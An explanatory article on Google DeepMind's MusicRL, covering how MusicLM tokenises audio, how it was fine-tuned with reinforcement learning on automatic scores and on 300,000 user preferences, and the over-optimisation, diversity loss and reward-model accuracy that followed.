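# MusicRL: Google DeepMind's 2024 training of a music generator on human preferences

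## How MusicLM makes music, and what its training left out

MusicRL is a set of three models that generate music clips from written descriptions. Google DeepMind made them from MusicLM, a text-to-music model Google published in 2023, by training it further (fine-tuning) to produce what listeners want. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, describes the system as the first music generator fine-tuned from human feedback.

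### Turning sound into tokens

A recording at MusicLM's sampling rate holds 24,000 numbers per second. That is far too many for a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, because the computation needed for its central operation grows with the square of the sequence length. In *AudioLM*, Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by converting audio into a much shorter string of tokens, each an entry in a fixed vocabulary. They trained a Transformer to continue the string, as a language model continues text, and converted the result back into sound. MusicLM keeps this design and adds a way to steer it with text.

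MusicLM uses two kinds of token. Acoustic tokens carry the detail of the sound and come from SoundStream, a codec in which one neural network compresses audio and another restores it. In MusicLM the compressing network produces 50 vectors a second. To turn a vector into a token, a quantiser replaces it with the closest entry in a codebook. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) explains that if a codec used 80 bits for each vector, a single codebook would need 2⁸⁰ entries, which no computer could store.

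They used a stack of small quantisers. The top one picks the best match from 1,024 entries and subtracts it from the vector, and each quantiser below does the same to what is left. Each choice takes 10 bits, so eight quantisers use all 80 bits but store only 8,192 entries in total. To restore the sound, the decoder adds up the chosen entries. MusicLM's stack has twelve quantisers, which produce 600 acoustic tokens a second. The coarse tokens from the top of the stack hold most of what a listener notices, and the fine tokens from the bottom hold small corrections.

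Semantic tokens represent the music's structure over longer stretches. Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues (2023), in *MusicLM*, derived them from w2v-BERT, a network trained to fill in masked stretches of audio, which requires learning patterns that span the gap. They recorded the activity of one of its middle layers 25 times a second, grouped the readings into 1,024 clusters, and used each reading's cluster number as its token.

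MusicLM uses both semantic and acoustic tokens because they have different strengths. Borsos and colleagues compared the two kinds on speech at the same bitrate. On a test of telling similar speech sounds apart, semantic tokens had an error rate of 5.6%, compared with 17.8% for acoustic tokens. But audio rebuilt from acoustic tokens was closer to the original, scoring 3.9 on a measure of likeness, compared with 1.4 for semantic tokens. A model that the researchers trained on acoustic tokens alone kept the speaker's voice but produced babble.

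The evidence for music is thinner and comes more from listening than from measurement. Agostinelli and colleagues held the semantic tokens of a clip fixed and generated the acoustic tokens several times. The results shared their genre, rhythm and part of the melody, but differed in reverb, distortion and sometimes the choice of instrument. When the researchers removed the semantic tokens altogether, an automatic measure of text match fell only from 0.51 to 0.49, though they could hear the long-term structure get worse. The idea has lasted, and *SpectroStream* (2025) describes a later codec, Mimi, that builds semantic information into the top level of the stack.

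### How the prompt gets in

Text reaches MusicLM through MuLan (Huang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), a model that places music and words in the same space. MuLan has two networks. One takes ten seconds of audio, the other takes a piece of text, and each produces a list of 128 numbers (an embedding). The similarity of a clip and a text is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, from -1 to 1. The networks train on thousands of audio-text pairs at a time, and the loss falls when a clip's embedding is closer to the embedding of its own text than to those of other clips' texts.

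MuLan was trained on pairs of music and text from some 44 million internet music videos. The text came from titles, tags, descriptions, comments and playlist names. Much of it has little to do with the music, and the researchers filtered out part of it. MuLan therefore measures roughly how well a clip fits the words people online tend to attach to similar music. MusicRL later uses this measure as a reward.

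The shared space also let MusicLM train without captions, which helped because well-captioned recordings are scarce. Agostinelli and colleagues converted each recording's MuLan embedding into 12 tokens and trained the model to produce the recording's semantic and acoustic tokens from them. To generate music, they used the embedding of the user's text instead, which works because MuLan places matching music and text close together. Training without captions let them use five million clips, totaling 280,000 hours of music. MusicLM also inherited MuLan's weaknesses. It handles negations ("no drums") incorrectly and does not follow instructions about the order of musical events.

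### Predicting the next token, and the version behind MusicRL

MusicLM learns to predict the next token, as language models do. At each position, the Transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and all the tokens so far, and training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the recording. Formally, training maximises the sum over t of log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, prompt), where aₜ is the token at position t. To make new music, the model samples a token from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats, so the same prompt yields a different clip each time.

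The original MusicLM used three Transformers in a row: one for semantic tokens, one for the coarse acoustic tokens from the top four quantisers, and one for the fine acoustic tokens from the other eight. Before fine-tuning, Cideron and colleagues merged the first two stages into one Transformer that works through a single sequence in which semantic and coarse acoustic tokens alternate frame by frame. They wanted to train these stages together because they judged that semantic and coarse tokens contribute most to sound quality, text match and overall appeal.

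Interleaving semantic and acoustic tokens makes sequences long, which is partly why AudioLM's designers kept the two apart. At the original MusicLM's rates, an interleaved 30-second clip comes to 6,750 tokens. Cideron and colleagues used a hierarchical transformer, similar to an earlier design for images, so that no network has to process the whole sequence at once. One network moves from frame to frame, and another fills in the tokens inside each frame.

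A separate model, SoundStorm, generated the fine tokens, filling in many at once. It begins with every acoustic token masked and works down the stack one level at a time, keeping its most confident predictions in each pass. This works because fine tokens depend mainly on the coarse ones above them and hardly on each other. In *SoundStorm*, Borsos, Sharifi and colleagues (2023) generated 30 seconds of speech in half a second on one of Google's AI chips, about a hundred times faster than AudioLM's method, with no loss of audio quality. Fine-tuning does not change SoundStorm. The MusicRL researchers use "MusicLM" to mean only the merged stage, the part that reinforcement learning can change.

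### What the training objective leaves out

Next-token prediction does not account for what listeners prefer. The objective rewards the model equally for imitating a superb recording or a dull one in the training data. It also scores one token at a time, always given the preceding part of a real recording, and never scores a complete clip that the model has generated.

*RL-Duet* (Jiang, Jin and colleagues, 2020) gives a stark example of this, using a model that wrote one line of a Bach duet to accompany another. The model predicted the next token correctly about 84% of the time when given real Bach as context, but when it built on its own output, it produced flat, monotonous lines full of repeated notes. Some of that monotony must come from always choosing the most probable note, whereas MusicLM draws at random. But drawing at random varies everything at once, and Cideron and colleagues point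 out that users want variety in melody or performance, not in whether the clip is any good or matches the prompt.

They name three properties that a generated clip should have:

- **Text adherence:** the clip matches its prompt.
- **Acoustic quality:** the clip sounds like a clean recording, free of artefacts.
- **Musicality:** the clip is pleasant to hear as music, whatever its prompt and however clean its sound.

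Automatic measures existed for text adherence and acoustic quality, but not for musicality. MusicLM's own listening test did not measure musicality or how much people enjoyed the clips, because Agostinelli and colleagues asked listeners which of two clips fitted a caption better and told them to disregard the quality of the music. MusicLM won 312 of its 600 comparisons, well ahead of two rival generators, while real recordings won 472 of theirs.

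Even the other two properties are less clear-cut than they look. A prompt such as "upbeat workout music" could mean a retro guitar solo to one person and technopop to another, so there is no single correct recording for the model to imitate. In 2026, Herremans and Roy still argued in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* that music generators often miss what people like because of the loss functions used to train them.

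### Training on a reward instead

Reinforcement learning can train a model on the finished clip. It treats MusicLM as a policy, which assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. The situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. The model generates clips, a reward function gives each one a score, called a reward, for how good it is, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Almost anything that produces a number can serve as the reward function. Researchers in machine translation had already used reinforcement learning to raise automatic translation scores.

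A simpler option is to generate many clips, score them all and keep the best. But this multiplies the computation needed for every request, and it depends just as much on a good scoring method.

Musicality is hard to define as a score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues faced the same difficulty in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), with tasks that people can recognise but not specify, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The robot learned its backflip from about an hour of human judgements, and the method also worked on Atari games, with people judging less than 1% of what the system did.

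The method moved from games to text, first for summaries and then for instructions in general. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described a problem much like MusicLM's, that predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks. They had contractors write example answers and trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to imitate them. Then they collected rankings of its outputs, fitted a reward model to the rankings, and fine-tuned GPT-3 against it. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. By the time of MusicRL, RLHF was the standard way to train chatbots. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that their model reflected the preferences of a particular group, mostly 40 hired labellers and the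 researchers who instructed them. This limitation matters more for music, where tastes differ more.

### Earlier rewards for music

Earlier work had applied reinforcement learning to music without using human judgements in the reward. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs, then fine-tuned it using rules adapted from a composition textbook. The rules rewarded melodies that stayed in key, started on the home note, resolved large leaps suitably, and introduced and repeated a motif. They penalised repeating a note too often. To stop the network from forgetting what it had learned from real songs, the method also penalised it for drifting from the original model's probabilities. MusicRL uses a version of that penalty.

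Fine-tuning cut the share of notes in over-repeated runs from 63% to almost zero, and listeners in a small online test (192 ratings) clearly preferred the fine-tuned melodies. But the size of each reward decided what improved. Over-repetition carried a 100-point penalty, while a melody with a single highest note earned only 3 points, and such melodies became rarer in all three versions of the fine-tuned network, falling from 65% to between 37% and 59%. Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that their rules were incomplete. In a second experiment in the same paper, on designing drug-like molecules, incomplete rules let the network score well by generating long chains of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add a penalty against them.

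Rules can also conflict. Jiang and colleagues give the example of one rule that penalizes flat melodies and another that encourages repetition, where the right balance depends on the style and the moment in the piece. When they applied some of the *Sequence Tutor* rules to their Bach duets with the original weights, the results had such odd rhythms and huge leaps that they left those results out of their listening test.

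Their own system, RL-Duet, mostly replaced rules with learned rewards. Six networks trained on Bach chorales scored each note by how probable it was in context. Some used both parts as context, one used only the machine's part, and one used only the human's. The researchers used several networks because a single one may mistakenly give bad music a high score, and others are likely to score it lower. They kept one rule, a penalty for excessive repetition. In 2,000 votes, 125 listeners preferred RL-Duet to plain next-note prediction about 58% of the time.

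That is a modest margin, and the reward may explain some of it. The networks had learned what Bach would probably write, so the reward still favored imitation, though judged over a longer stretch. Even complete and consistent hand-written rules have a similar problem, because music theory describes common practice in certain styles and only approximates what people enjoy. Both systems also worked with written notes in narrow settings, single melodies or Bach duets, while MusicLM produces finished audio in any genre, and no textbook has one set of rules that covers lo-fi hip-hop, mariachi and Gregorian chant.

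Cideron and colleagues used automatic scores for the two properties that had them and turned to listeners' choices for the rest.

| Model | Starting point | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R | MusicLM | Automatic scores for text adherence and acoustic quality |
| MusicRL-U | MusicLM | A reward model fitted to about 300,000 pairwise preferences from users |
| MusicRL-RU | MusicRL-R | The same user-preference reward model as MusicRL-U |

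## MusicRL-R: training on automatic scores for text match and sound quality

MusicRL-R is MusicLM fine-tuned to raise two scores at once, one for how well a clip matches its prompt and one for how clean it sounds. Software computes both scores, so nobody has to listen to the clips during training.

### The two rewards

The reward for text adherence is the MuLan score, the cosine similarity between MuLan's embeddings of the prompt and of the clip. MuLan takes 10 seconds of audio and MusicRL's clips last 30, so Cideron and colleagues cut each clip into three segments, scored each one and averaged the results. Because this average ignores how the segments fit together, a clip that switched to a different song in the same style every 10 seconds could score as well as a coherent one.

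The quality score comes from a Conformer, a network designed for speech recognition that adds convolution to a Transformer. The researchers trained it to predict the average rating, from 1 to 5, that people would give a 20-second clip for sound quality. They used 5,000 clips, some made by people and some by MusicLM, and had three people rate each one, so the automatic score is based on about 15,000 human ratings. The researchers told the raters to judge only acoustic quality, so that a good tune would not raise the rating of a noisy recording. For a 30-second clip, they averaged the scores of the first 20 and the last 20 seconds, which counts the middle ten seconds twice.

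MusicRL-R's reward is a linear combination of the two scores. The researchers rescaled quality from a 1-to-5 range to a 0-to-1 range because early experiments worked best with both rewards on the same scale. In the final results, training on both rewards raised quality by 0.9 points on the original scale and the MuLan score by 0.13. With equal weights and no rescaling, the quality gain would count for about seven times as much as the MuLan gain, and the model could earn a high reward while mostly ignoring the prompt. After rescaling, the quality gain is about 0.23, less than twice the MuLan gain.

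### The training loop

This stage uses written captions but no recorded music. The model generates a clip for each caption, and the two reward functions score it. More than nine-tenths of the captions came from LaMDA, a Google language model, which described 150,000 popular songs when given their titles and artists. Cideron and colleagues turned its answers into 4 million sentences about music. They added 35,333 sentences and 23,906 short tags from MusicCaps, the captioned dataset released with MusicLM, and 300,000 prompts from users. They trained on 90% of the captions and kept the rest for evaluation.

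Without recordings to imitate, the model can improve only by making some kinds of output it already generates more common and others less common. For example, if it never produces a convincing bagpipe sound, it can't be rewarded for one.

### The objective, term by term

The algorithm is a version of REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods for training a policy on rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Cideron and colleagues print the objective, which training maximises, in a form equivalent to this:

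J = (1 − α) Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (Rₜ − V(sₜ)) − α Σₜ Σₐ log [π(a | sₜ) / π₀(a | sₜ)]

Here aₜ is the token the model generated at position t, and sₜ is everything before it. π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen starting model, and α sets the balance between reward and penalty.

In the first half of the formula, raising log π(aₜ | sₜ) makes the chosen token more likely in that situation, and the bracket after it sets the size and direction of the change. Rₜ is the total reward from position t to the end of the clip. Because the rewards apply to whole clips, Rₜ is the same at every position. Thousands of token choices therefore share a single score, which doesn't show which of them made the clip good. The algorithm relies on averaging over many clips, so that choices that tend to appear in better clips become more likely over time.

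V(sₜ) is the baseline, a second network's estimate of the reward the clip will receive, given what the model has generated so far. It makes the averaging less noisy. An ordinary MusicLM clip gets a reward of about 1.2 if the MuLan score and the rescaled quality score are simply added. Because every clip's reward would be positive, training without a baseline would raise the probability of every choice, even in poor clips. With a baseline of 1.2, training makes the choices in a clip that scores 1.3 more likely and those in a clip that scores 1.1 less likely. The baseline network starts as a copy of MusicLM and learns by minimising the squared gap between its estimates and the actual rewards, Σₜ (Rₜ − V(sₜ))².

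The second half is the penalty, which is meant to be a KL divergence. As printed, however, it adds up the log-ratios for all tokens in the codebook with equal weight. A true KL divergence weights each log-ratio by the token's current probability:

KL = Σₐ π(a | sₜ) · log [π(a | sₜ) / π₀(a | sₜ)]

The difference can reverse the penalty's effect. Suppose there are only two tokens, which start at 50% each and move to 90% and 10%. The true KL divergence is 0.37, which lowers the objective. The printed sum is −1.02, which would raise the objective, and it would keep rising without limit as the second token's probability approached zero. The printed formula would therefore push the model away from its starting point. The researchers describe the method as KL-regularised and report KL divergences for every run, so the formula is probably a misprint and the code probably used the weighted version.

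The version of the paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning lists a KL strength α of 0.001 and learning rates of 0.00001 for the model and 0.0001 for the baseline. Training ran on 128 cores of Google's TPU v5e chips. All the MusicRL models use the same algorithm and settings and differ only in their rewards and starting points.

### What the scores show

Cideron and colleagues trained three versions of the model for 20,000 steps each, one on each reward alone and one on both.

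| Reward used in training | Quality score (1 to 5) | MuLan score (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (MusicLM) | 3.5 | 0.58 |
| Quality only | 4.6 | 0.61 |
| MuLan only | 4.1 | 0.71 |
| Both (MusicRL-R) | 4.4 | 0.71 |

The two rewards barely conflict. Training on both produced the full gain in MuLan score and about four-fifths of the gain in quality score, with only a slight increase in KL divergence.

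Training on the MuLan score alone also raised quality by 0.6 points, more than half the gain from the quality reward, while training on quality alone hardly changed the MuLan score. This may be because most of the music people post and describe online is cleanly recorded, so MuLan may place audio full of artefacts far from any description.

A later experiment on a different kind of generator showed the same pattern. In *DRAGON*, Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a diffusion model, which makes music by gradually removing noise, on 20 different rewards. One was the CLAP score, which works like the MuLan score but uses another embedding model. Another was an aesthetics score, which predicts listeners' 1-to-5 ratings. The model trained on the CLAP score beat the original on CLAP for 60.1% of prompts and on aesthetics for 68.7%. The model trained on the aesthetics score beat the original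 on aesthetics for 85.2% of prompts but on CLAP for only 52.2%, close to chance.

The rise in the MuLan score from 0.58 to 0.71 shows that the model got better at producing audio that MuLan matches to the prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the music fits the words. MusicLM receives the prompt as a MuLan embedding, and the reward measures how close MuLan places the clip to that same embedding, so the score is not an independent test. MuLan has trouble with negation, so it might place "no drums" close to music with drums. Clips with drums would then earn a higher reward, and the score would still rise.

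The quality score has a milder version of this problem, since the same Conformer provided the training reward and scored the results. The MuLan-only run didn't train on the Conformer's score, so its rise to 4.1 is better evidence of cleaner sound than the quality-only run's 4.6. Listeners also preferred MusicRL-R to MusicLM in 83% of the comparisons that had a winner, but they gave each clip one overall rating, which doesn't separate text match from sound quality.

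Another way to avoid this circularity is to learn the text-match score from human preferences. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a song generator whose developers collected human preferences separately for musicality, lyric accuracy and prompt alignment, and trained a reward model for each.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model is reliable only for clips similar to those it was trained on. The Conformer was trained on human recordings and on MusicLM's output before fine-tuning. As reinforcement learning changes MusicLM, its clips become less like either of these, and the Conformer's scores become less reliable. Some scores will be too high, and reinforcement learning will then train MusicLM to produce more of the clips that receive them.

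Cideron and colleagues also scored clips from the quality-only run with their user-preference reward model, which played no part in that run's training. The preference score began to fall after 10,000 steps on the quality reward, and the researchers took this as a sign of over-optimisation. That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence consists of one learned model's scores for another's output, and no listeners compared clips from before and after the decline began.

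The researchers' main defence was to use an earlier version of the model. They trained MusicRL-R for 20,000 steps but kept the version from step 10,000, which they picked by hand after looking at the automatic scores and listening to the music.

Bai and colleagues tested a reward-trained model with listeners. They had trained it on an aesthetics predictor, which learned from 2,301 ratings of 1,676 clips. The predictor scored this model above the original in 85.2% of comparisons, while 21 people comparing five-second excerpts preferred it in 60.2%. Some of that gap would exist anyway, because listeners disagree and five seconds gives them little to judge. But a second model, trained without human ratings to match the statistics of real recordings, beat the original in 78.3% of comparisons on the aesthetics score and 61.0% with listeners. Listeners therefore didn't favor the first model more,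 despite its seven-point lead on the predictor, and the researchers attributed this to overfitting to the predictor.

Training on an aesthetic reward can still improve the music if it stops in time. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) fine-tuned a small model that writes piano music as MIDI, a list of notes and their timings. They converted its output to audio and used ratings from Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics, a model trained on human scores, as the reward. After 200 rounds of training, which took 50 minutes on one consumer graphics card, 14 listeners rated the fine-tuned model's excerpts about 1.2 points higher on a 10-point scale than the original model's. The new excerpts had more notes, fewer pauses and wider dynamics. All the listeners were computer science researchers at one university, so the result may not hold for the wider public.

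The same experiment showed how rough the reward was. Many of the model's ten-second excerpts scored higher than recordings of Oscar Peterson and of Vladimir Ashkenazy playing Chopin, which Jonason and colleagues attributed to the limits of the rating model. The reward was meant to capture enjoyment, but it was partly measuring sound quality, since playing the same notes with a different sampled piano sound raised the average "content enjoyment" score for a set of pieces from 5.3 to 6.6.

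### Loss of diversity

MusicRL reports no measure of diversity, though its training objective gives good reason to expect a loss. The reward scores one clip at a time, so ten near-copies of a good clip get the same total reward as ten different good clips. Only the KL penalty favours variety, and it is weak, with a strength of α = 0.001. With a true KL divergence, the policy that maximises the objective gives each clip a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r(1 − α)/α), where r is the clip's reward. If one clip scores 0.01 higher than another, its probability relative to the other's grows about 22,000-fold. Training moves towards this optimum but stops long before reaching it.

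The MuLan reward has mixed effects on variety. It discourages the model from producing the same clip for every prompt, since a mariachi song would score badly for "a gregorian chant". But it also pushes all clips for a single prompt towards the same point in MuLan's embedding space.

Studies that measured diversity found that training on rewards reduced it. Jonason and colleagues trained their piano model for 1,000 rounds instead of 200, and then also removed the KL penalty. The aesthetic scores kept rising, but the pieces became more alike. The researchers averaged 1,000 outputs into one chart showing which notes sound at which times. Varied music would make this chart blurry, but the heavily trained models produced distinct patterns.

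In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in a model that plays chords under a live melody without knowing what comes next. The model's main reward measures how well the chords fit the melody. They tracked diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set contains. Reinforcement learning raised the share of melody notes that belonged to the current chord from 37% to 48%, but cut the Vendi score from 29.5 to 20.8. A musician who tried an earlier system trained in a similar way complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

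This happened despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, the same as in MusicRL, although the two rewards are on different scales. Wu and colleagues found the penalty insufficient and added a discriminator, a network that learns during training to tell the model's chord sequences from real ones. The model earns extra reward for sequences that the discriminator mistakes for real ones, and endless repetition is easy to detect. The Vendi score recovered to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of real music, and the chords fitted slightly better than before. In sessions with 12 experienced musicians, the new system was rated higher than the earlier one for how quickly it adapted and how much control the players felt they had. The two systems also differed in their training data, so the simulations are better evidence of the discriminator's effect.

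A discriminator would bring recordings back into MusicRL's training, along with some of the pressure to imitate them that reinforcement learning was meant to relieve. The alternative is to reward diversity directly, which Bai and colleagues could do because their method scores whole sets of clips. It generates two batches, swaps clips between them one pair at a time, keeps each swap that raises the better batch's score, and trains the model towards that batch and away from the other. Using the Vendi score as the reward raised diversity by 41% but made the music worse, because noise and wrong notes also add diversity. When each training step used either the Vendi or the aesthetics reward, chosen at random, both scores improved.

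Their results also suggest that scoring clips one at a time is partly responsible for the loss of diversity. Rewards that compared each song with a reference collection reduced diversity by 17.7% on average, while rewards that compared the whole output with the collection reduced it by only 3.2%.

The most direct follow-up is *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation* (2025), by MusicRL's lead author, Cideron, with Agostinelli and colleagues. It started from MusicRL-R and trained it to imitate a guided version of itself. The guidance steers each prediction towards the prompt and away from the phrase "Bad audio quality." This training improved quality but greatly reduced variety. Raters who compared pairs of clips made from the same prompt found MusicRL-R's pairs more diverse than the distilled model's 81% of the time, with ties counted as half a win.

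The researchers added a diversity reward, which is higher when two clips from the same prompt have less similar embeddings. With a strong diversity reward, raters judged the new model as diverse as MusicRL-R, and it still beat MusicRL-R on quality 58% of the time. Averaging the weights of this model and the quality-focused one gave the best quality, a 72% win rate against MusicRL-R, but raters found MusicRL-R more diverse in 72% of comparisons. Because MusicRL-R is the starting point throughout, these comparisons don't show how much variety it had already lost relative to MusicLM.

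The diversity reward was also exploitable. The model trained hardest on it scored higher than MusicRL-R on the automatic measure of diversity, but raters heard no difference. Some of its clips had excessive background drums, which the researchers traced to a likely bias in the embedding model.

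## MusicRL-U: training on 300,000 choices by users

MusicRL-U is MusicLM fine-tuned with a reward model trained on listeners' choices. Nobody told the listeners what to listen for, so the reward could capture musicality, which no automatic score measured.

### Collecting the choices

Google opened MusicLM to the public through AI Test Kitchen, a website for trying its experimental AI. Visitors typed a prompt or picked a suggested one, and MusicLM generated two 20-second clips. They could then give a trophy to the one they preferred or skip. Cideron and colleagues kept only choices by people who had listened to both clips. After filtering, they had 300,000 pairwise preferences.

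The site didn't tell users how to choose, because the researchers wanted to capture each user's overall taste without steering people towards particular qualities. The drawback is that nobody knows why a clip won. A user may have liked its tune or heard a glitch in the other clip.

Cideron and colleagues give several reasons for preferring users to paid raters. Crowdsourcing services often employ people in countries where a product isn't available, and musical preferences vary between cultures. Raters also work for pay, so researchers have to tell them how to judge, and the instructions can introduce biases. Users have a real interest in the music they generate. Cost usually keeps rater datasets below 100,000 comparisons, while a public product can collect far more.

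The argument about population holds only if the voters resemble the people the model is for, and visitors to an experimental Google website are not a representative sample of music listeners. The researchers describe their data as feedback from hundreds of thousands of users, but 300,000 is the number of choices, and one person could make many. They don't report how many users there were or their countries or ages.

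In the conference version of the paper, Cideron and colleagues warn of majority bias, in which a model trained mostly on one demographic group's feedback may marginalise other musical styles. They recommend seeking feedback from more diverse groups and building tools to detect such biases, but don't report doing either.

### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each clip, while the data only show which of two clips won. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects the two. It gives every clip a score r and assumes that the chance of clip A beating clip B depends only on the difference between their scores:

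P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the user chooses A. If the user chose A, the training loss for this pair is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the user chose B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training makes a larger correction to the scores. Adding 10 to every score would change none of the predictions, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

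The model also merges opposed tastes into one score. If 100 users ask for "upbeat workout music" and compare a technopop clip with a guitar solo, 60 might always prefer technopop and 40 always prefer the guitar. The best fit then scores technopop higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41. The result would be the same if all 100 users were nearly indifferent and each chose technopop 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes technopop more common for everyone, including the 40 who prefer the guitar. If the users split evenly, the two clips get equal scores and training favors neither, even though every user has a consistent preference.

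The reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn that people who ask for metal want loud guitars. But it has no information about the user, and two people with different tastes often type the same prompt. Collecting more votes would only make the estimate of users' average preference more precise.

### The reward model and its 60% accuracy

Cideron and colleagues built a reward model that produces one score from the prompt's text and the clip's audio tokens. They trained it on 285,000 of the pairs and kept 15,000 for testing. When they trained it from scratch, it predicted users' choices no better than chance, so they started from MusicLM's weights instead. This makes sense because a single choice between two clips carries very little information, and MusicLM had already learned musical patterns from recordings. After 10,000 steps on batches of 32 pairs, slightly more than one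 pass through the data, the reward model picked the clip the user preferred in 60% of the test pairs.

That is only ten points above chance, but people may not do much better. Cideron and colleagues judged 156 pairs from the dataset themselves and agreed with the users 60% of the time. For comparison, they cite 73–77% agreement in OpenAI's data on preferences between text summaries. They conclude that musical preference is inherently subjective.

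The team's 60% is a rough estimate, since with 156 pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 68%. Someone who types "upbeat workout music" also knows which kind they mean, and the team didn't. And both clips in a pair came from the same model and the same prompt, so many pairs may have been close to ties, which even people with identical tastes would disagree about.

Even if the true agreement rate were exactly 60%, the reward model could still have room to improve. One person's choice is an imperfect guide to another's because it reflects individual taste, whereas a perfect predictor would always pick the clip that most people prefer.

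Let p be the share of listeners who prefer the more popular clip in a pair. Two random listeners agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while the perfect predictor matches a random listener with probability p. How far apart these are depends on how disagreement is spread over the pairs:

- **Spread evenly:** if p is the same for every pair, 60% agreement means that p is about 0.72, because 0.72² + 0.28² is about 0.60. The perfect predictor would be right 72% of the time.
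- **Concentrated:** if listeners are unanimous on one pair in five and split evenly on the rest, they agree in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of cases. The perfect predictor would also be right 60% of the time.

Other patterns of disagreement give a ceiling between 60% and 72%. Given the uncertainty in the team's estimate, the ceiling could be as high as 80%. The reward model might therefore be at its limit or well short of it. The researchers could have found out by asking several users to judge the same pairs, which would have shown how disagreement is spread.

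### What the users responded to

Cideron and colleagues then tried to work out what influenced the users' choices. They retrained the reward model with parts of its input missing, and checked how often the two automatic scores from MusicRL-R matched the users' choices.

| Method of picking the winner | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Reward model, full input | 60% |
| Reward model without the prompt | About the same |
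| Reward model with 3–5 seconds of audio | 56% |
| Higher quality score | 53.3% |
| Higher MuLan score | 51.6% |

The researchers concluded that text adherence was not a main reason for users' preferences, since the prompt made little difference and the MuLan score predicted their choices hardly better than chance. They judged sound quality to be a better signal, but only part of the explanation. They reasoned that quality stays fairly constant through a clip, so a few seconds should be enough to judge it. Since the reward model was less accurate when given only a few seconds, something that takes longer to hear must also matter.

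They identify that something as musicality only by ruling out other explanations. In their introduction, they go further and say the experiments demonstrate that "user preferences strongly correlate with musicality". They had no measure of musicality, so they could not have calculated a correlation.

The automatic scores may also be poor measures. MuLan was trained on music paired with loosely matched text, and the quality model may not detect small differences between two similar clips. Users might care about both properties and still often disagree with these scores.

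Another is that the two clips in a pair differed too little. MusicLM generated both from the same prompt embedding, so they may often have matched the prompt about equally well and had similar sound quality. In those cases, even users who cared about these qualities couldn't have based their choice on them.

The cropping test has problems too. The reward model scored ten points above chance without cropping and six points above chance with only 3–5 seconds of audio, so most of its advantage over chance came from what is audible in a short excerpt. Longer excerpts are also more likely to contain a glitch, so the other four points may not come from musicality alone.

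Playing clips backwards is a more direct test, since it keeps the same frequencies but reverses the musical order. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *TuneJury* on eight clips with a newer reward model, and the average score fell from −0.10 to −0.74. That suggests the score depends on how music unfolds over time, although it may also have fallen because individual notes sound unnatural in reverse.

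### Newer reward models and easier pairs

TuneJury is a small network built on existing audio and text models. Kim and colleagues trained it on about 17,500 pairs from four public datasets, roughly a sixteenth as many as MusicRL's reward model was trained on. It picked the preferred clip in 71% of 2,035 test pairs. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, had 31 annotators compare 4,027 pairs of clips from 23 generators. Their best reward model predicted the annotators' musicality preferences 78% of the time.

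Better models may explain part of the improvement over MusicRL's 60%, but the pairs were also easier to judge. These datasets include many comparisons between different generators, and some generators are much better than others, so a reward model can do well by learning what the better ones sound like. TuneJury's average scores ranked the generators in its largest dataset almost exactly as listeners did, with a correlation of 0.98. MusicRL's reward model could not rely on differences between generators, because all its pairs came from a single one.

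Accuracy also depends heavily on how different the clips are. TuneJury was right 46% of the time on the tenth of pairs where its two scores were closest, and 97% on the tenth where they were furthest apart. It was right 91% of the time on one dataset for which Kim and colleagues paired only songs whose expert ratings differed by at least half a point.

TuneJury's accuracy depended heavily on how familiar the generators were. On Music Arena, a website where visitors vote between clips from two generators, its accuracy fell from 72% on earlier votes to 54% on votes from February and March 2026. Four of the eleven generators in the newer votes were missing from its training data. When the researchers added a correction for each generator, based on about 100 of the new votes, accuracy rose by about five points. They attribute part of the remaining drop to pairs that were hard to judge in any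 case.

Human agreement was higher in these studies too. Three of Ma and colleagues' annotators judged the 500 test pairs again and matched the original musicality choices 75% of the time. Unlike MusicRL's users, the annotators had instructions, which told them to ignore the prompt and listen for qualities such as memorable melody, steady rhythm and clean production. Sharing these criteria probably made the annotators agree more. The criteria also broadened the meaning of musicality, since Cideron and colleagues count clean sound as a separate property.

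The reward model's 78% is slightly above the annotators' 75% agreement. The difference is within the margin of error, but a real difference would not be surprising, because by the same calculation as before, a perfect predictor could score anywhere from 75% to 85% when annotators agree 75% of the time.

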